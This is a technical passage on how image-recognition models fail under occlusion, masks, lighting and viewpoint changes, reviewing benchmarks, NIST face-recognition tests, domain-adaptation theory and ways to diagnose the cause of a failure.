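Zhu and colleagues are right that a limited training set is unlikely to cover all the ways of hiding an object, but that alone doesn't prove that learning must fail. Fashion-MNIST pictures have 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible pictures. Networks still learn to classify new ones from 60,000 examples because they pick up rules that apply to many pictures.

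A simple rule could also cover most patterns of occlusion. Suppose a network has one detector for each cell of the 7 by 7 grid and classifies an image as a bus when at least ten of them detect a piece of bus. If each detector works independently of the other cells, the network has to learn only 49 detectors, and it will be right on all but about five in a million patterns. Many patterns are also unrealistic. For instance, a single rectangular obstacle can produce only 36 of the 512 patterns in the 3 by 3 grid.

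Experiments are needed to determine whether a real network learns such a rule. Misleading features from the occluder can make the rule fail. Training on unobstructed pictures also does little to teach the rule, so some developers erase patches of their training pictures.

The margin of error for an average depends on the number of test pictures and hardly at all on the number of possible occlusion patterns, so 400 independent pictures with randomly chosen patterns are enough for the usual margin of about four points. They may miss a rare pattern that always causes a failure, so testers should add any that would be dangerous at the site.

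### Early tests of people and networks

Zhu and colleagues trained networks on 4,049 unobstructed pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. They tested the networks on 500 other pictures, each with two to four animals, pieces of furniture or other objects pasted over the vehicle. In 77% of the test pictures, the occlusion rate was between 60% and 80%.

The three convolutional networks scored 89.8% to 94.7% on pictures without occluders and 50.0% to 62.6% on the same pictures with them. Guessing would give 20%. A model that Zhu and colleagues built to recognise vehicles from their parts scored 67.0% on the occluded pictures. All these networks are now old, and they were trained only on unobstructed vehicles, so the results don't show what training on partly hidden ones could achieve.

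The published score for people was 93.3%, but this is probably too high. The 25 participants had unlimited time and typed the name of the object inside a red box, without knowing that there were only five possible answers. Zhu and colleagues left out 5,359 of the 24,700 usable responses because they fitted either none of the five classes or more than one. If all of these counted as errors, people's accuracy would be about 73%, which is probably too low because people would have got some of those pictures right if they had chosen from the same five classes as the networks. Even 73% is higher than any model's score.

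OOD-CV-v2 tests occlusion by pasting people, animals and plants over 40–60% of the object. Occlusion reduced performance more than any of the other five nuisance factors. The classification accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 83.9% to 58.5%, a drop of 25.4 points, although the paper's text gives 15.4. Unusual surroundings caused the next largest drop, 18.8 points, and unusual poses the smallest, 7.8. The detector Faster R-CNN lost three quarters of its score, falling from 40.6 to 10.0 in mean average precision. The detector may have lost more partly because Zhao and colleagues cropped the pictures to the object for classification, while the detector had to find the object and draw an accurate box around it.

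The occluders also covered part of the surroundings, so the drops in accuracy partly reflect lost context. To measure only the effect of hiding the object, a test should leave the background visible.

Zhao and colleagues also made separate test sets that combine two factors. When objects were both hidden and in unusual poses, ResNet-50 scored 40.1%. If the two factors had caused errors independently, its accuracy would have been

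83.9 × (58.5 / 83.9) × (76.1 / 83.9) = 53.1%

The product rule that predicted most of Abbas and Deny's results for rotation and resizing would therefore have overestimated accuracy here, possibly because an unusual pose leaves fewer familiar parts in view and the occluder then hides some of those. A system that will encounter overturned vehicles behind obstacles needs to be tested on that combination.

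### Does the model know that something is hidden?

A model may correctly name a half-hidden bottle without detecting that part of it is out of view. This matters when a robot has to grasp the bottle or a program has to estimate the length of a partly hidden truck. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision-language models perceive occlusion, using O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 pictures.

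Liu and colleagues built the pictures in layers, starting from photographs in which the target was fully visible, so they knew exactly what the occluder would hide. GPT-4o suggested an object that might plausibly appear in the scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background. Software pasted it in at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o chose the most natural result. The researchers then checked 40,000 of these pictures by hand and kept 1,365, rejecting those that looked unnatural or in which the target had become unrecognisable. In some of the remaining pictures, the new object doesn't overlap the target, so that "no" is sometimes the right answer.

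There are five types of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people, the best model overall (Gemini 2.5 Pro), GPT-4.1 and the best open model (Molmo-72B).

| Question | Guessing | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one named object partly hide another? | 50.0 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 73.1 | 63.2 |
| Is the named object partly hidden? | 50.0 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
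| Which description fits the complete object? | 25.0 | 91.3 | 66.3 | 51.1 | 54.4 |
| Reasoning from the complete object, such as how many tyres a truck has | 25.0 | 84.0 | 51.1 | 37.4 | 45.1 |
| What share of the object is hidden, to within a range of 5 points? | 25.0 | 79.0 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Average | 35.0 | 89.6 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 51.6 |

The 22 models' average scores ranged from 33.0% to 62.2%. Larger models did not always score higher. The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 scored 5.2 points above the 14-billion version, but the 78-billion version brought no further gain. Liu and colleagues tested three models with and without lengthy reasoning before the answer, and the reasoning raised each model's score by about five points.

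The most common error was overlooking occlusion. Most of the open models recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden objects as hidden, and 61% of their errors in estimating the hidden share were underestimates. This bias makes some scores hard to interpret. One model answered only 38.5% of the questions about whether an object was hidden correctly, which suggests that "yes" was the right answer more than half the time. If so, a program that always answered "yes" might have beaten several of the models.

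Models also got worse at describing the complete object as more of it was hidden. Their average accuracy fell from 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least 40% was. The human scores combine all levels of occlusion, so they don't show how the level of occlusion affected people's accuracy. On the questions that required reasoning from the complete object, models also did worse when the answer was a number, averaging 34.1% compared with 39.1% for other answers.

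The gap between people and models is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Only three volunteers took the test, and each answered a different set of 500 questions. The comparison with random guessing may also make the models look better than they are, because they can probably answer some questions without the picture, as on MMBench. All 22 models date from 2025 or earlier, and many have had successors.

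### Face recognition with masks

Mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic caused a sudden distribution shift for face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the effects before and after developers had time to respond. It tested verification, in which an algorithm compares two photographs and accepts them as showing the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the algorithm rejects, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts.

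In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms submitted before the pandemic. They used software to draw masks on photographs of travellers entering the United States and compared these with unmasked photographs from visa and other immigration applications. At a threshold that accepted one impostor in 100,000, the best algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of people without masks. With the largest masks, which hid about 70% of the face, this rose to about 5%. Some algorithms that wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of people without masks rejected 20% to 50% with these masks.

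For the median algorithm, errors increased as the mask sat higher on the face. A mask that left the nose uncovered multiplied the false non-match rate by about 10, one that covered the nose normally by 25, and one that reached almost to the eyes by 36. Most algorithms also made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones. Ngan and colleagues did not know why, but the result shows that the appearance of even a plain occluder can affect accuracy.

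In November 2020, a follow-up report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added 65 newer algorithms. Their median error rate with masks was about 25% lower than the older algorithms' rate. Some developers cut their error rates by up to a factor of ten, and slides from NIST (2020) show one developer's rate falling from 43% to 5% within months. The best algorithms improved much less and still rejected about 5% of people in the largest masks. NIST didn't know which developers had adapted their algorithms for masks, so general progress may explain some of the improvement.

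The follow-up also tested pairs in which both faces were masked. For most algorithms, the false match rate at the same threshold was 10 to 100 times higher, probably because the masks made different faces look more alike. A threshold that had let through one impostor in 100,000 would let through between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Counting only false rejections would have missed this increase, because many algorithms rejected fewer genuine pairs when both faces were masked.

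By December 2023, NIST's continuing test covered 263 algorithms. According to *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary by Neurotechnology, which sells one of the algorithms, the lowest false non-match rate was 0.60% with masks, more than four times the 0.13% without. These figures are for a stricter threshold, which accepts one impostor in a million, so comparing them directly with the 2020 figures understates the improvement.

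More recent accounts of NIST's work give little information about masks. A list of NIST's face tests in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) has no separate entry for masks, and *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (Biometric Update, March 2026) discusses results for police mugshots and border photographs. Buyers who need a current figure may have to measure it themselves, which Ngan and colleagues recommend anyway, with the algorithm, camera and masks they will actually use.

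Masks drawn onto photos by software do not reproduce a real mask's effect on the camera. A dark mask can make automatic exposure brighten the whole picture until the skin around the eyes is overexposed. In a 2020 US Department of Homeland Security test of real masks, the camera failed to capture a usable picture in 14% of attempts with masks and 6% without, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. A better matching algorithm cannot correct those failures, because it never receives a usable picture.

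### When too little is visible

Some errors under occlusion are avoidable, while others occur because the visible part could belong to several different objects. Human accuracy gives a first estimate of how many there are of each. If people are right on a share h of the pictures and a model on a smaller share m, the model's errors divide into two parts:

1 − m = (h − m) + (1 − h)

The first part, h − m, is a minimum for the avoidable errors. The second part may include errors that no observer could avoid.

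The estimate of avoidable error depends heavily on how testers measure human performance, h. The best ordinary network in Zhu and colleagues' test was wrong on 37.4% of the hidden vehicles. If human accuracy is the published 93.3%, at least 30.7 percentage points of that error were avoidable. If it is the lower figure of 73%, only about 10 points clearly were. People and models should therefore choose from the same list of answers. People also need enough time, and they must not have seen the unobstructed picture beforehand.

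Averages can also hide which pictures were impossible, so it is better to sort the pictures one by one. A tester could show each picture to five people and ask them to choose from five classes. If they were all guessing at random, the chance that at least four would be right is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067

or less than 1%. When four of the five are right and the model is wrong, the tester can usually count the error as avoidable. People may have relied on the background too, so it helps to show other participants the same scene with the object completely hidden.

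Human failure to identify a partly hidden object is weaker evidence than human success, because a model can sometimes use details that people miss. If another model reliably identifies the object without relying on the background, the visible part must contain enough information. For example, newer algorithms matched masked faces that older ones had rejected, so much of the early error came from the algorithms rather than from the loss of the nose and mouth.

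If neither people nor the best available models can identify an object, the system should report that the picture doesn't show enough. Testers should group such pictures separately and count how often the system gives a confident answer anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a case in which police acted on such an answer. They arrested Christopher Gatlin after a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The picture could not support a reliable identification, and the police had no corroborating evidence.

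## Finding the cause of a failure

If people can name a half-hidden van and a model can't, the picture contains enough information to identify the van, and the fault is in the training data or in what the model learned from them. Finding the cause saves money, because collecting more night pictures won't help a model that fails for some other reason.

### Why a good test score leaves other conditions open

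Two models with the same outputs on the n training images have the same average loss, whatever they do on other images. Suppose the roadside developers have ten classes of vehicle and only daytime pictures. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 night pictures, and a flexible enough model could produce any of them without changing its daytime loss. Trained models usually do much better at night than a random labelling would, because training tends to produce rules that still partly work at night, such as rules about a vehicle's outline. But neither the loss nor a held-out test on daytime pictures measures how well those rules work at night.

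*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives an idea of how much models can differ even when they are trained the same way. It compares 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet identically except for the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the starting weights. It also compares 30 copies of a larger network, all pretrained on the same 300 million images and then fine-tuned separately. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

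| Test pictures | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

Two copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds can easily differ by three or four points in accuracy on pixelated pictures, even when they are equally accurate on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was little help in predicting which copy would do better. But the copies averaged 56 points lower on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, so an unlucky seed explains only a small part of the loss.

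Taori and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on ordinary test images predicts its accuracy on shifted images well, but they compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely. The line they fitted predicts the same shifted accuracy for any two models with equal ordinary accuracy, so it can't help a developer choose between them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also warns against using ordinary accuracy for that choice, and adds that high accuracy under one shift may be accidental and not recur under another.

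### A bound on the error in new conditions

A theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) limits how badly a model can do on a new distribution. The source, S, is the distribution of the training images, and the target, T, is the distribution in use. For a model h that chooses between two classes,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error rate on source images. The second is half the distance between the two distributions, which depends on the kind of model:

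½ d(S, T) = the largest value, over all pairs of models g and g′, of |P_S(g ≠ g′) − P_T(g ≠ g′)|

Here P_S(g ≠ g′) is how often the two models disagree on source images. The distance is large if some pair of models disagrees much more often on one distribution than on the other. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model of this kind can achieve.

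To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest combined error on source and target images. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on target images than on source images. On source images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

The bound is nearly useless for day and night pictures, because a network can almost always tell them apart, however well it recognises the vehicles in both. Suppose a model that only has to distinguish cars from trucks in the roadside task has a daytime error of 5%. A second model could call every bright picture a truck and every dark one a car, and a third could call everything a car. If brightness identifies day and night correctly 95% of the time, the second and third models disagree on 95% of day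 pictures and 5% of night pictures, so ½ d is at least 0.90. Adding the 5% daytime error makes the upper bound on night error at least 95%, while tossing a coin would give an error of 50%.

The other terms cause trouble too. Nobody can calculate λ without labelled target images. Estimating the distance from m unlabelled pictures of each kind adds

4 × √((2D × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where 1 − δ is the confidence level and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the models can produce. With D at one million and 10,000 pictures of each kind, this comes to about 178, although an error rate can't exceed 1. In deep networks, D grows faster than the number of weights.

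In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 bounds of this type and found that none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. They calculated four on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, choosing tasks in which every kind of target image also occurred in the source. All four exceeded 1 at first, but some became informative when they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation. The best bound that needed no target labels weighted each source image by how much more common that kind of image was in the target than in the source. This is the reweighting from the day-and-night example, and it fails in the same way when the source has no night pictures.

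Testing on 400 labelled night pictures is therefore much more informative than any of these bounds. The theorem still helps separate two problems. If the distance is large, the training images may lack something that better data could supply. If λ is large, no model of this kind does well in both conditions, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that even reducing the distance to zero may not be enough.

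### Five causes and how to check for them

| Cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The image lacks the information | Show people the picture as the model receives it | People fail too |
| Training lacked the condition | Search the training images | Few or no examples for any class |
| Training had the condition, but never with this class | Count training images by class and condition | No examples for the class that fails |
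| The model relies on a shortcut | Swap the suspected cue and keep the rest fixed | The answer changes with the cue |
| The model is unstable even within its trained range | Make small changes inside that range | The answer changes although training covered the condition |

A failure can have several of these causes at once, so a positive result on one check is no reason to skip the others.

In the check with people, it is easy to use the wrong picture size. A camera may record pictures 4,000 pixels wide, but many classifiers shrink them to 224, which reduces a van 200 pixels wide to 11. If people recognise the van in the original but not in the shrunken version, shrinking the picture removed detail they needed to recognise it.

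A tester can search the training images by hand if the collection is small, like the roughly 12,400 pictures that Zhao and colleagues kept from PASCAL3D+. For larger collections, a random sample gives an upper limit on how common a condition is. If none of 300 randomly chosen pictures was taken at night, night pictures make up less than about 1% of the collection, with 95% confidence. In a collection of 400 million, that could still be nearly 4 million pictures, so with web-scale data a tester does better to run a picture the model got wrong through an image encoder and look at the training pictures with the most similar outputs. If the developer keeps the training data secret, a tester can fine-tune the model, where possible, on a few hundred pictures of the condition and see whether accuracy recovers on other pictures of it.

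Searching the training pictures for a condition alone can miss classes that never appear in that condition. Suppose a collection has 20,000 cars by day, 5,000 cars by night, 3,000 bicycles by day and no bicycles by night. A developer who searches for night pictures would find 5,000 and might not notice that none of them show bicycles. Because every night picture shows a car, a model can lower its loss by treating darkness as a sign that the object is not a bicycle. Accuracy at night would then fall mainly for bicycles, whereas a complete lack of night pictures would probably affect cars as well. The same can happen when training includes a viewing angle for some classes but not for others.

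### Shortcuts and texture

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink predicted the label in the training pictures. The marks wouldn't be there if the network had to diagnose a lesion before a doctor did.

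Retraining a network with several random seeds can help to explain why it learned a shortcut. If all the retrained copies fail in the same way, the shortcut probably improves accuracy on the training data, and the developer has to change the data. The ink is an example: it contained real information about the doctors' judgement, so using it could improve any network's accuracy on those pictures. If only some copies fail, other rules fit the data equally well, and which rule a network learns depends on chance.

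To test whether a model relies on the background, a tester can cut a boat out of a photo and paste it onto a road. Accuracy could also drop because of the pasting itself, for example because it leaves unnatural edges. The tester should therefore also paste the boat onto a different stretch of water and compare accuracy on the two pasted versions.

Texture is the best-known suspected shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Convolutional networks mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that this result shows a texture bias. It points out that the texture covered the background as well as the object and often included pieces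 of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 pictures and measured how much of their original accuracy image-recognition networks and 20 people kept. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as a wheel or a handle. A smoothing filter reduced texture but kept most edges. An older version of ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the overall shape was disrupted, 80% when texture was reduced and 28% when local shapes were broken up. When local shapes were broken up, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, and ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

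These results are good evidence that newer training reduces dependence on local shape, because every network was tested on the same shuffled pictures. They are weaker evidence that networks make little use of texture, because the shape test was much harsher. By the researchers' measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling in a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Training data also affects which cue a network relies on. In the same tests, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A network that relies on colour is likely to have more trouble under coloured street lamps, so the tester should run the swap on the cue that the new conditions will change.

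### Changing one factor in a rendered scene

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, changed one factor at a time in rendered scenes to test whether a model's correct answer would change if, for example, the camera were above the object. Their dataset, NVD, has 272,000 images of 92 household objects in a kitchen, under 27 lighting conditions. In one set the object turns in steps of 15 degrees, and in another the camera moves around it in steps of 30 degrees. In the remaining sets, the camera rises from the front to directly overhead, the object shrinks to a fifth of its size, or one of three other objects slides in front of it.

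The models had trained on photographs, so they might fail on a rendered mug just because it was rendered. Their accuracy was 81% to 87% on ImageNet but only 21% to 43% on NVD as a whole. To separate the effect of the changed factor from this general difficulty, Ruiz and colleagues chose an easy reference condition for each set and calculated

conserved share = pictures right in both conditions / pictures right in the reference condition

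If a model correctly identifies 60 mugs from the reference angle and 45 of those same mugs from above, its conserved share is 75%. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the model's top five predictions, because the dining table under the objects is also an ImageNet class.

When objects were viewed from directly above instead of at 45 degrees, the best model kept only about 73% of its correct answers, and the others kept a smaller share. Larger models and those pretrained on more data generally kept more of their correct answers under every kind of change. ConvNeXt usually handled changes in angle and size better than Swin, a vision transformer of similar size and accuracy, while Swin did better when much of the object was hidden.

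Two of the sets also help to separate pose from lighting as causes of failure. In one, the camera moved around the object, so the direction of the light relative to the camera changed along with the pose. In the other, the object turned in front of a fixed camera and the scene's lighting stayed the same. ConvNeXt's lead over Swin was smaller in the second set, which suggests that part of its lead in the first came from handling light better. The occlusion pictures revealed some reliance on context. Some wrong answers became right, more often with ConvNeXt, when a red die, a bookend or a green block came into view, although none of these objects indicates what the main object is.

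The conserved share is biased because it starts from correct answers and so can only record losses. A model that changes answers at random, spoiling some and correcting others, would get a low conserved share even if its overall accuracy stayed the same. Testers should therefore report corrected answers too. NVD also has limited variety despite its 272,000 pictures, with 15 pillows but only one microwave, all in the same kitchen.

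### Failures inside the trained range

All the causes so far involve something missing from the picture or the training data, or a misleading cue in the data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tried to exclude both in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects from 11 classes, using 40 three-dimensional models per class and 1,000 pictures of each model. Every object had the same plain material and every picture the same background, so neither texture nor background could serve as a shortcut.

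Ten numbers described the camera: three each for its position, the point it looked at and its upward direction, and one for its field of view. Each picture had one to four lights, each described by 11 numbers for its position, aim, size and colour. The researchers drew all these numbers at random from fixed ranges and used the same ranges for training and testing, so the test conditions were in-distribution.

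The networks still made many errors, and Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera positions and lightings where these occurred. They then searched for failures close to pictures that a network had classified correctly:

1. Start from the camera settings of a correctly classified picture.
2. Draw several slightly different settings at random, render a picture for each and run the network on it.
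3. If the network misclassifies any of them, stop and record a failure.
4. Otherwise, keep the settings that made the network least confident in the right class, and draw the next batch around them.
5. Give up after 15 rounds.

The search stayed within the training ranges and added no noise to the pixels. A second version changed the lights instead of the camera. The table gives each network's ordinary accuracy on the 3D models used in training and the share of correctly recognised pictures for which the search found a failure. The average size of the change, as a percentage of the range, is in brackets.

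| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Failure found by moving the camera (%) | Failure found by changing the light (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 (1.8) | 42 (6.5) |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76 | 58 (1.8) | 36 (5.4) |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 (2.3) | 40 (7.0) |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 (2.2) | 25 (6.7) |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 58 | 85 (1.3) | 65 (4.6) |
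| DeiT, a vision transformer | 63 | 85 (1.3) | 51 (4.5) |
| DeiT, distilled version | 64 | 86 (1.2) | 55 (4.5) |

The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are designed to reduce the effect of small sideways shifts, but they still failed after small camera movements in about half the cases. Each figure is an average of ten runs with 20 pictures each. If every run used new pictures, the margin of error for ResNet-18's 71% is about 6 points.

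The search looks for the worst nearby picture, so these shares don't measure the chance that a random nudge of the camera causes an error. They also depend on ordinary accuracy. If a network that is wrong on 25% of pictures made its errors at random, any 20 nearby pictures would include at least one error 99.7% of the time. In the table, the camera figures fall almost steadily as ordinary accuracy rises, so they are weak evidence that transformers are less stable by design. Some views of untextured objects may also be hard for people.

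An experiment without pictures avoids the problem of low ordinary accuracy. Madan and colleagues trained small networks to separate two non-overlapping groups of random points. The networks were more than 99% accurate, yet the search found a failure near almost every correct point until the training set was very large. Describing each point with 100 numbers instead of 20 raised the data needed for stability almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers even 10 million points weren't enough. Adding 20,000 of the failures to a training set of 100,000 points didn't help. Stability also depended partly on chance, since retraining one stable network from new starting weights raised the share of points with a nearby failure from 14% to 99%.

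The networks failed even though their training data evenly covered the full range of every camera and lighting setting, so conditions missing from the training data can't explain every failure. More data might still help. With one light, a picture depends on 21 numbers. Dividing the range of each into a low and a high half gives about 2.1 million combinations, over four times the number of pictures in the collection, so in that sense the data were still sparse. The experiment with points suggests that enough data can bring stability, but the amount needed may be far too large to collect.

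A team can test its own system for this kind of instability by moving the camera slightly within its usual range and counting how many answers change. It can also retrain the model with another seed and compare the answers. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, pairs of the 50 ResNet-50 copies gave different answers 16% of the time, although their overall accuracy was almost identical.

### When two conditions change at once

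ResNet-50's accuracy was 40.1% on pictures of occluded objects in unusual poses, but would have been about 53% if the two effects were independent. Accuracy was also below the level expected from independent effects for every other pair of factors for which Zhao and colleagues report classification results. The predictions below use the same product rule, and all figures are percentages.

| Unusual factor | Alone | With unusual pose: predicted | With unusual pose: measured | With unusual shape: predicted | With unusual shape: measured |
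|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 67.6 | 61.3 | 47.1 | 55.4 | 45.7 |
| Context | 65.1 | 59.0 | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.0 |
| Weather | 71.5 | 64.9 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 48.3 |
| Occlusion | 58.5 | 53.1 | 40.1 | 47.9 | 36.7 |

The measured accuracy is 9 to 16 points below the prediction in all eight cases. An unusual pose alone lowers accuracy by only 7.8 points, from 83.9% to 76.1%, so it looks like the least serious of the six factors. When another factor is already unusual, adding an unusual pose lowers accuracy by a further 18 to 22 points. Testing one factor at a time would therefore have badly understated the risk from unusual poses.

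A failure can't always be divided among separate causes. Occlusion lowers the score by 25.4 points when the pose is ordinary and by 36.0 when it is unusual, so how much of the loss is due to occlusion depends on what else has changed. A tester who has a picture with two unusual factors should remove each one separately, then both together, and record all the results.

These numbers may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one network and ten classes, and the occluders were pasted in. The combined tests also used different pictures from the single-factor tests, so some of the shortfall may come from pictures that were harder in other ways. The shortfall was only 3 to 8 points for a network that estimated an object's pose instead of its class, and Abbas and Deny found almost none when they combined rotation with resizing. For the roadside camera, multiplying the separate results gives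 a first guess at accuracy on half-hidden vehicles at dusk, but the true figure could easily be 10 or 15 points lower. Measuring it requires pictures of half-hidden vehicles at dusk.

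## Training on broader data

If a failure comes from a gap in the training images, developers can collect more images, but a larger set is not always more varied. Suppose the roadside developers have 10,000 daytime pictures and take another 10,000 on other sunny days. The model may get slightly better at recognizing vans in daytime, but its average training loss still doesn't include errors on night pictures. Replacing 2,000 of the original pictures with night ones would make the set more varied without making it larger.

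### Filling in a grid of classes and angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, measured the effect of variety alone. (Madan's search for failures inside the trained range came later.) They arranged pictures in a grid with a row for each class and a column for each viewing angle, so each cell held pictures of one class from one angle. The experiment had five steps:

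1. Hold out one cell from each row and column for testing.
2. Choose some of the other cells for training, with equal numbers from each row and column.
3. Fill the chosen cells with a fixed total number of images and train a network on them.
4. Test the network on new images from the chosen cells and on images from the held-out cells.
5. Repeat with a new network and more cells, keeping the total number of images the same.

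Every network was therefore trained on every class and every angle, but never on the held-out combinations of the two. One dataset of rendered street scenes had five car models and five ranges of angle, which made 25 combinations. Five were held out, and the training set was fixed at 3,400 images, so a network trained on ten combinations had 340 images of each, and one trained on all 20 had 170. Another dataset had 70,000 training photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and others used handwritten digits in different positions or sizes. The networks had no pretraining and had to identify both the class and the angle. Their score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which is the square root of their product.

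Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as training covered more cells, even though each cell had fewer images. Accuracy on new images from the trained cells fell somewhat because the training task was more varied. A developer who used only an ordinary in-distribution test would therefore have chosen the less varied training set, which gave lower accuracy on the held-out combinations.

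More images of the same cells would probably not have had the same effect, because Madan and colleagues had already added images to each collection until accuracy on held-out combinations stopped rising. They also tested whether the extra cells helped only because their angles were closer to the held-out ones. Accuracy still rose when they started with the closest angles and added increasingly distant ones.

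The score combines two tasks, and accuracy on each task alone didn't rise at every step. Each angle was present for some classes, so the experiment also gives little evidence about conditions that are missing for every class. But the researchers also trained the car networks only on views from the front to the side, tested them on views from the side to the back, and found that variety helped there too.

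Separate networks for an object's class and viewing angle did much better than a single network for both on combinations of class and angle that were missing from the training data. On trained combinations, the single network did as well or slightly better. The separate networks kept their advantage even with an eighth as many neurons in total, so size didn't explain it. A robotics team that needs both class and angle should therefore try separate networks before choosing a single one.

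### Neurons that respond to a class from any angle

A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes from a picture. Madan and colleagues averaged each neuron's response over the pictures in each cell and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. They called the class with the highest average response the neuron's preferred class. If a is the average response to that class and b is the average response to all the others, then

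selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest response to the preferred class − lowest response to it)

where the highest and lowest responses are taken across the viewing angles. For example, a neuron might respond like this:

| Class | Front | Side | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tank | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The neuron's preferred class is the bus, to which it responds with an average of 0.90, and its average across the other six cells is 0.15. Its selectivity is therefore (0.90 − 0.15)/(0.90 + 0.15), or 0.71, and its invariance is 1 − (1.0 − 0.8), or 0.80. A neuron that responded 1.0 to the front of a bus, 0.1 to its side and rear, and 0 to everything else would have a perfect selectivity of 1 but an invariance of only 0.1, so it would be of little use for recognising a bus from the side.

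Madan and colleagues combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which gives 0.76 for the neuron in the table and 0.32 for the other. For neurons that responded more selectively to an angle than to a class, they swapped the roles of class and angle. The median combined score in the last convolutional layer rose as training covered more cells, and it was higher in separate networks than in shared ones, matching the pattern in accuracy.

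This account of how variety helps is plausible, but it doesn't prove that such neurons cause the improvement. The grid of responses covers all combinations, including the held-out ones, so a network that handles those well is likely to score well on invariance anyway. Switching off the high-scoring neurons and measuring the loss of accuracy would test this more directly.

### How CLIP learns from captions

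Web-scale pretraining gives up control over the grid in exchange for a much larger collection. CLIP's training task is to match each picture in a batch to its caption. If s(i, j) is the scaled similarity between the outputs for picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i in a batch of n pairs is

−ln( e^s(i,i) / [e^s(i,1) + … + e^s(i,n)] )

The full loss also includes the reverse task of finding the right picture for each caption. Suppose a picture of a bicycle has a similarity of 4 to its own caption, "a bicycle by a wall", 2 to "a motorbike in the rain" and 1 to "a plate of pasta". The right caption then has a probability of 84%, and the loss for matching the picture to its caption is 0.17. If the batch also contains "a bicycle by a wall at night", with a similarity of 3.5, the probability falls to 56% and this loss rises to 0.58.

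To lower that loss, the image encoder has to encode whether it is night, so training on captions doesn't make its whole output invariant to light. Captions can still help with recognising the bicycle, because those for day and night pictures share the word "bicycle", and training therefore moves the encoder's outputs for both kinds of picture towards similar text embeddings.

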